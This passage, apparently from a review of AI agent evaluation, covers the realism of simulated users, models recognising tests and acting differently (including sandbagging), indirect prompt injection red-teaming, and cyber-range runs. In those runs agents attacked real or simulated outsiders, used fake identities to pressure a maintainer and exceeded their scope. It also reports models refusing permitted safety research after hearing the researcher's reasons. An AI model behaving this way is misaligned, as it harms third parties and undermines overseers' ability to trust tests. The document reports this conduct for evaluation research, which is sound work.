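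Jain and Sandhu used a language model to judge how well simulated users followed their scripts. They did not measure how much the simulated users resembled people. A simulator that follows its script perfectly could still be much more patient than any real customer.

### Which simulator, and which people

The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks with four simulators. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Jain and Sandhu found a larger range, from 64.4% to 79.6%, so two developers who test the same agent with different simulators can report scores about 15 points apart.

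Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five runs the agent completed with GPT-4o as the customer. By design, the average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

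Selection partly explains the result for the hardest tasks. It makes their original scores too low, just as it makes the top score on a leaderboard too high. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Selection can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks, and regression to the mean would have raised the score towards that average. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

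The simulator matched some groups better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

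The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those over 55, the gap was almost 19 points, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. A company that tested its agent with one standard simulator would not see that some of its customers were likely to get worse service.

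Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulators. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations from each group. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulators and 24% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40% of the failures with simulators and 62% of those with people. Developers who study only simulated failures may therefore spend too little time helping customers who are confused or leave something out.

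### What simulators are good for

Simulated users are cheap enough that a developer can rerun a test after every change to an agent, which would be impractical with people. In Jain and Sandhu's study, simulating users with Gemma-31B, a small open model, cost less than two cents per conversation, or about $7 for all 375 tasks, and the model followed its instructions fully in 84.5% of conversations. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that pace 375 tasks would take nearly 60 hours. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for customer service agents, uses a simulated customer so it can run without human involvement.

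Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator sometimes reasons badly or approves a product without checking it. They reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should be able to cope. This reasonably answers the complaint that simulators make mistakes, but it doesn't help if simulators rarely make the mistakes that people make.

Like other flawed parts of a benchmark, a simulator could misstate success rates and still rank agents correctly. But it could also distort the ranking, because a talkative simulated customer may help an agent that rarely asks questions more than one that asks carefully. Neither human study could test whether rankings hold, because each paired people with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with a second agent, but only with simulated customers.

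Better instructions don't reliably make simulators more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to limit its politeness, it matched Indian and Kenyan participants more closely but speakers of Standard American English less closely.

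### Checking simulators against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. Benchmark developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. If they use human conversations to improve a simulator, they should test it on different conversations.

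A human sample can also correct the score. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with a simulator. (These figures are invented.) On a random 100 of those tasks, it succeeds on 74% with the simulator and 60% with people. The corrected estimate is

$$75\%+(60\%-74\%)=61\%.$$

This estimate of how well the agent does with people is more precise when the agent succeeds on the same tasks with simulated and human customers. If the results differ on 16 of the 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points. If they differ on 30, it is about 5 points, so adding the 1,000 simulated conversations is no better than using the 100 human results alone.

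Caban similarly proposes measuring how closely success rates with simulated and real users agree in absolute terms. He warns that agreement among graders can't replace this check, because graders may all agree about a conversation that no real customer would have. The human sample also has to resemble the agent's customers. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that a sample of only Standard American English speakers would make the simulator look more accurate than it is for other speakers.

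### Why role-players are not customers either

The people in both studies were paid to pursue goals written by someone else. In one task from Seshadri and colleagues' study, the customer's card can't cover an order, and the instructions list four things to try in turn, from splitting the payment to cancelling everything. A participant can easily forget the third, and the grader may then count a failure. Real customers don't have to remember a script, so some of the failures attributed to people may come from the experiment itself.

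Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the vague or careless behaviour that simulators lack. A role-player also has no money at stake when a refund fails, and may complain less than a customer who needs it.

The most important difference is that real customers can decide they don't want something. Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) studied this using 2,790 real conversations between parents in China and a matchmaking service's sales agent, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

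The simulator matched eventual buyers well but made parents who never paid seem too interested. Among these parents, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real messages suggested that the parent was considering the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, the simulator asked about the price where a real parent had written "Busy".

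Telling the simulator that it could lose interest almost removed the average error. But the simulator still seemed a little too keen compared with non-buyers, and it was now too reluctant compared with buyers. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem. But some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the parent knows how interested they are, while the simulator has only the conversation to go on. Even a simulator that perfectly imitated the average parent at each point would be too keen compared with non-buyers and too reluctant compared with buyers.

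These results come from one service, and no human checked the classifications. Even so, they suggest a risk for sales agents. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated parents seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. A developer who tuned a sales agent with this simulator would probably make it too pushy. The risk is smaller for an agent that handles returns, because most of its customers already know they want their money back.

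## Do agents behave the same when they recognise a test?

A simulated customer's polite, complete sentences can also reveal to an agent that the customer isn't real. This raises three separate questions: whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so unprompted, and whether it then acts differently. The test result is misleading only if the model acts differently.

Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate of $m_1$ when it believes it is in a test and $m_0$ when it doesn't. It has this belief in a share $q_T$ of test runs and a share $q_D$ of real ones. If the test and deployment are otherwise alike, the misbehaviour rate in deployment exceeds the rate in the test by

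$$(q_T-q_D)(m_0-m_1).$$

If $m_1$ were 1%, $m_0$ 4%, $q_T$ 99% and $q_D$ 5%, misbehaviour would occur in about 1% of test runs and nearly 4% of deployment runs. There is no gap if $m_0$ and $m_1$ are equal, however easily the model recognises tests, or if the model suspects a test just as often in deployment as during testing.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Williams and colleagues have since measured this in more detail with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model the full transcript of a run and asked it whether the run came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model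 behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the process that oversees the model.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the run as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

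When GPT-5.2 responded to replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This supports replay, though its record as a forecast is mixed. However, the openings of these conversations came from GPT-5.2's own users, so the comparison leaves out any clues that a new model might find in an older model's conversations.

The figures of 99% and above come from the separate copy, which saw a finished transcript and answered a direct question, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 noticed nearly every test while it was working. The copy relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

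A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six open models. Anyone can inspect such a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They took 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one presented the user as real and the other as an AI evaluator. Then they averaged the difference in activations:

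$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i^{\text{real}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\big].$$

The further a new prompt's activations lie in the direction of $v$, the more the prompt resembles real use. In all six models, this measure separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts. Using each model's best layer, a user's prompt scored higher than a benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no hint that the model recognised a test, and prompts that scored as test-like were hardly more likely than others to make the model mention one. The benchmark prompts also differed from users' prompts in topic, style and length, though Heidari and colleagues think their matched pairs limit this problem.

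A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Claude Mythos acted on its awareness of being tested, but its written reasoning showed no trace of that awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the models' awareness of being evaluated as significant and not always stated.

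Even counting how often a model mentions being tested is difficult. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that one measure showed more of these mentions for that model than for recent models, while another showed fewer. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

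### Suppressing the recognition

Models often behave better in a test when they mention that it may be one. According to Bharadwaj's summary, work by AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. But the correlation alone doesn't show that suspecting a test causes the better behaviour. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, and the model might refuse just as firmly if a real user sent it.

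The purpose a model attributes to a test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of the model's abilities from reasoning that treats it as a test of the model's limits. Both kinds were associated with more refusals than reasoning that mentioned no test. But on a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the user as testing its abilities, according to the paper's abstract. An evaluator who counts all mentions of testing together could reduce the total without affecting the mentions that matter for safety.

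To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition and keep the rest of the test the same. They usually do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction such as $v$ to the model's activations while it writes. This should make the situation seem more like real use. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

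Anthropic has used steering on several models. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less and misbehave more, according to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In Claude Opus 4.6, steering modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the deployer, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, takes this as some evidence that the model may help with harmful requests more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, Anthropic says, the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and it would do the same with a real request.

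Steering may also change behaviour directly. A direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that represents "refuse", so that suppressing one weakens the other. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and three versions of OLMo 3, another open model. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning, and selected the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity in the sentences that didn't mention a test.

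Mentions of tests fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, which is consistent with recognising a test making it more cautious. But the loss of mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, which also occurred in responses that didn't mention a test.

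Many of the selected neurons turned out to contribute directly to refusal. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the intervention makes to the neurons' combined output, and $\hat r$ a direction of length 1 that represents refusal. Then

$$\Delta'=\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

is the same change with its direct effect on refusal removed. When Feng and colleagues applied $\Delta'$ instead of $\Delta$, mentions of tests stayed rare but about half of the lost refusals came back. That half was a side effect of the method. The remainder may reflect awareness that the model doesn't put into words, since the intervention also lowered an internal measure of awareness, or it may reflect something else these neurons do.

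Anthropic's steering results could include a similar side effect of unknown size. However, QwQ-32B is much weaker than the Claude models, and refusing a harmful request is simpler than deciding whether to deceive someone during a long task.

Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two such experiments with different results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The paper also cites steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which both the direction and size of the effect differed between models. Evaluators therefore have reason to treat good conduct in an obvious test with some caution, but they have no standard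 figure for correcting the results.

### Unrealistic environments and suspicious tasks

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of a model's awareness of being tested. The environment may be noticeably unrealistic, for example because a tool returns obviously fake output. Or the task may be so unusual or high-stakes that a test seems the most likely explanation, even when the environment is convincing.

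Souly and colleagues tested whether an agent working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In one type of task, the agent had to help change a model's values, and in some versions that model was the agent itself. Another language model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. To make the simulation more realistic, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied its tools and the way it manages the conversation.

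To measure the effect of the environment alone, researchers took real Claude Code sessions from AISI's work, summarised the tasks, and had agents repeat them in a simulated environment. They then showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be a test. Because the tasks were alike, the model had to rely on the environment to tell the sessions apart. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

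Next, Souly and colleagues compared the real sessions with sabotage scenarios in the same simulated environment. This time the models identified the tests with high accuracy, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Many of these mentions were passing thoughts, and the model then carried on as if the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning.

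Such figures also depend on which attempts Souly and colleagues count. The model running the test can rewind the conversation and try again, and often does so after the agent mentions a test. Counting only the final attempt would therefore understate how often the agent mentions a test, so they also report averages over all attempts and whether any attempt contained a mention.

Awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, but it isn't always a problem. If a company really asked an agent to help change the agent's own values, the agent would probably suspect a test then too. For that task, $q_D$ would be close to $q_T$ in the formula above, so the test would still be a fair guide. This reasoning fails if the test contains clues that the real task wouldn't, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity for sabotage.

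Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do safety research that they considered inappropriate. One anecdote from real work suggests that these refusals also occur outside tests. A researcher at AISI wanted to use Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher explained why the work was important, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even then. The lack of confirmed sabotage is harder to interpret, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

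### More realistic tests

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) evaluates two ways to make simulated tests more convincing. Both build on Petri, in which an auditor model tests another model by simulating the user and the tools.

The first method, critique refinement, spends more computation on each of the auditor's moves:

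1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool response.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. The auditor goes through this twice for each draft.
4. The four winners compete in pairs, and the auditor uses the overall winner.

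The second method, DISH, is for coding agents. It runs the model inside the same software that real users use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so the instructions and tool definitions are genuine. DISH intercepts the messages between the software and the model so that the auditor can still control the situation.

To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the test. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have a win rate of about 50%.

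| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Ordinary Petri, coding tasks | With DISH, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but the models still recognised most tests. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods worked best on coding tasks, though it raised GPT-5.5's win rate only to 9%.

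Part of the remaining difference comes from the tasks, since many of the scenarios are rare in real use. To isolate the effect of the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulated sessions with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with its original. The better of the two methods still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues' near-chance result for earlier Claude models may therefore not hold for newer ones, although the two studies used different real sessions and different questions.

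The win rate probably overstates how often a model recognises a test while working, just as mentions understate it. A model that compares two transcripts side by side can find differences it would miss in a single conversation. Nobody has checked these rankings against human judgement, and the same model supplies the criticism, picks the best version and judges the final transcript. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, raises a related concern about Anthropic's own tests, that agreement among evaluators may reflect shared assumptions when most of them come from one family of models.

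As the auditor's moves became more natural, the conversations also drifted away from the behaviour the evaluator wanted to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how closely GPT-5.5's tests followed their original purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer ordinary tests with many attempts, they found more worrying behaviour but in less realistic conversations. Longer tests are therefore better for finding as many failures as possible, while critique refinement is more useful to an evaluator who suspects that a model is behaving well only for the test.

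If models generally behaved well because they recognised tests, more realistic tests should expose more misbehaviour. Making tests more realistic through critique refinement raised the average score for worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered it for GPT-5.5. The likely reason is that refinement also changed the content of the tests. Ordinary tests often made a harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The realistic versions hid the harm in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary tests came largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions no longer provoked them. These results therefore can't show how much of the change came from the models being less suspicious.

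Other studies also give mixed results. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a system for testing Google's Gemini agents. Its developers reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero by making the environments more realistic and nudging the agents less towards misbehaviour. The less realistic tests had made the agents look worse than they were. Ivanov, who built a highly realistic alignment benchmark, reports that making it less realistic didn't change the models' behaviour, but notes that another paper did find an effect.

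Evaluators can also avoid simulating most of the conversation. LURE, another method that Ahlqvist and colleagues describe, replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. The resulting tests are almost as realistic as genuine conversations. Unlike an ordinary replay, LURE lets the evaluator choose what to test, but the final request is artificial, so the agent could still recognise the test.

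### Why capability tests are less affected

Success on a capability test shows ability whether or not the agent knew about the test, so the CRUX team could tell its agent about the evaluation. Williams and colleagues' data also suggest less cause for concern about capability tests. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 recognised capability tests about as reliably as alignment tests, but the monitors found no reasoning about alignment tests in the capability tests.

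The argument applies more to what an agent can do than to how well it will usually work. An agent that expects a grader may check its code more carefully than it would for a customer. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. So a company that uses a benchmark score to predict everyday work should still care whether the agent recognised the test.

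Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the main exception, as when o3 gave wrong science answers on purpose. A high score still shows ability, but a low one may mean that the model lacks the ability or is holding back. This ambiguity matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, because a developer may apply weaker safeguards when the score is low.

One way to check whether a model holds back when it recognises a test is to suppress the recognition and see whether the score rises. When Feng and colleagues did this in their open models, accuracy on general-ability benchmarks didn't change, so those models don't seem to have been holding back because they recognised the test. But an ordinary benchmark gives a model little incentive to fail on purpose, so the same check would be more informative on a test whose result decides whether the developer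 releases the model.

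## What do adversarial tests and live systems add?

A customer service agent can handle thousands of ordinary emails correctly and still obey one that somebody wrote to mislead it. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that an agent does something harmful when it receives input $x$. Benchmarks and replays estimate the average of $f$ over ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for the input that makes $f$ as large as possible:

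$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim W}[f(x)]}_{\text{ordinary use}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\underbrace{\max_{x\in A}f(x)}_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $W$ is the workplace's usual mix of inputs and $A$ is the set of inputs the attacker can send. If one email in ten million would make the agent send out customers' records, the average over $W$ is close to zero, but an attacker who finds such an email can send it every day.

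Logs of past use contain no attacks tailored to a model that hasn't been released yet. Evaluators need people or programs to search for such attacks, and the failure rate they report depends on how hard those people or programs search.

### Old attacks and new ones

Much of the evidence concerns agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The weakness is hard to remove because current agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as a single input.

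In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), CAISI, the centre for AI standards at NIST, measured how much the choice of attacks affects test results. It tested an agent in AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings that include an office and a bank. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

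The model is long out of date, so the 81% can't be used to estimate how vulnerable today's agents are. But the agent looked more than seven times as vulnerable once the testers adapted their attacks to it, and the same could happen with any model that developers have tested only on known attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

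$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries with probability $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$, and in 100 tries with probability 99.4%. This probability is the attacker's pass@k, and the deployer needs the agent to resist all k attempts.

CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% over repeated tries. If each attack had had a 57% chance on every try, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25, so their success rates must have differed widely. Some probably worked almost every time, while at least one kept failing. Retrying helps an attacker only when the attack has some chance of working, so evaluators should calculate the success rate over repeated tries for each attack separately and then average the results.

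The average also gives the same weight to attacks with very different consequences. One of CAISI's five attacks made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, while another made it steal the user's files and demand a ransom. The ransom attack could matter more even if it succeeded much less often.

In deployment, tries may not be independent either. A company might notice the first failed attack and block the sender, so the formula would overestimate the risk. Or the attacker might learn from each failure, so the formula would underestimate it.

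### A public competition

Some evaluators invite the public to attack agents because a few red-teamers can't try everything. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules. A later competition on the same platform, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers, focused on hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

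Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

The 0.5% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 can't safely be put into the retry formula, which would give an attacker a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 20 tries, because the rate probably varied between scenarios. In the competition, the model faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 each. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Some of this difference may be due to participants spending more time on some scenarios than others, but the model was probably much weaker than average in the other 13. A company should therefore look at results for scenarios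 like its own.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke, which real attackers usually don't. But the rates also average over beginners and failed drafts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. When the researchers tried the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on each of the other models, they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, far more often than the typical participant's attempts.

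The researchers also tried their saved attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Of these attacks, 16% worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a real improvement against those attacks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also improved against known attacks before CAISI's testers adapted. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who relies on such a claim needs to know whether the testers looked for new attacks on the newer model.

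Automated attackers make that search easier. Gray Swan trained one, called Shade, partly on techniques from its competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Shade attacked a new model at points in 85 real agent sessions. The report advises caution in comparing models on this test, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models, and a model may look safer only because the attacker has practised on a different one.

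### The case for closed simulation

Agents can also attack other systems. Evaluators measure hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has permission to break into. In 2026, several agents went on to attack systems outside the exercise. The safest way to study this behaviour is to simulate the outside world too, so that an attack harms nobody and the evaluator can rerun the same situation with one detail changed.

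*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI ran before the model's public release. Most of the 100 scenarios began partway through a difficult hacking exercise, when earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available. Another language model wrote the responses of every tool and website. The researchers counted how often the agent attempted a supply-chain attack on a project outside the exercise, meaning that it tried to put malicious code into software that other people use.

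GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs despite being told not to, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block hacking.

Simulation also let the researchers test a remedy. They added one sentence to the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, though they didn't prevent every attack. Running this experiment on the live internet would have exposed strangers to 30 attempted attacks.

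In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person might have refused, which is one reason the rate could be lower in an ordinary company.

A closed environment also limits the damage from evaluators' own mistakes. In December 2026, AISI reported tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weakness. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. However, a configuration error had given the agents more initial access than AISI intended. This made the results harder to interpret, but it put nobody outside at risk because the agents had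 no internet access.

Even without that error, 12 successes in 12 runs would be weak evidence about real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off and that the network had no security staff to respond to an attack. The network also had no real users, cloud services or old, neglected systems. The lack of security staff made the agents' task easier, but adding neglected systems might have made it easier still. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the agents' results.

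### AISI's live runs of July 2026

AISI built the Astra simulation after an incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

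AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would; the agents had not escaped from a sandbox. AISI also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. This mistake explains only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

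Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used messages, accounts and files that one agent had left online. On the live internet, one run can change the conditions for the next, which a sandbox that resets before each run prevents.

### Why neither figure is a deployment rate

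Neither the 10 runs in 122 nor the 29.2% is an estimate of how often a customer's agent will attack someone. AISI gave the agents very hard hacking tasks with no human supervisor, and switched off safeguards that customers can't switch off. The simulated scenarios were also designed to resemble situations in which models had already misbehaved.

To turn such a figure into a deployment rate, an evaluator would need at least two more numbers. Let $s$ be the share of real sessions that resemble the test, $a$ the attack rate in the test, and $b$ the share of attacks that the safeguards block. The rate of completed attacks from such sessions is then roughly

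$$s\times a\times(1-b).$$

If one session in 100,000 resembled the test ($s = 0.00001$) and safeguards blocked 90% of attacks ($b = 0.9$), the 29.2% would become about three attacks in ten million sessions. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of either. In a developer's own hacking evaluations, however, $s$ may be close to 1 because the tasks are similar, and $b$ may be close to 0 because the safeguards may be off. AISI's results are more relevant to those evaluations than to an office assistant.

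OpenAI's own tests of the same two models instead favoured Astra. In one test, based on the Hugging Face incident, a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks. Astra may therefore behave better in most situations but worse in the ones that AISI simulated. A company that saw only one of these tests could easily misjudge which model is safer for its purposes.

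### When the agent thinks nobody is real

Another problem with the simulated rates is that an agent may attack more readily if it has worked out that the target doesn't exist. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI ran its simulation on eight models and read their reasoning for signs of this.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final stage of an attack | Runs in which it stated that tool results were fabricated |
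|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
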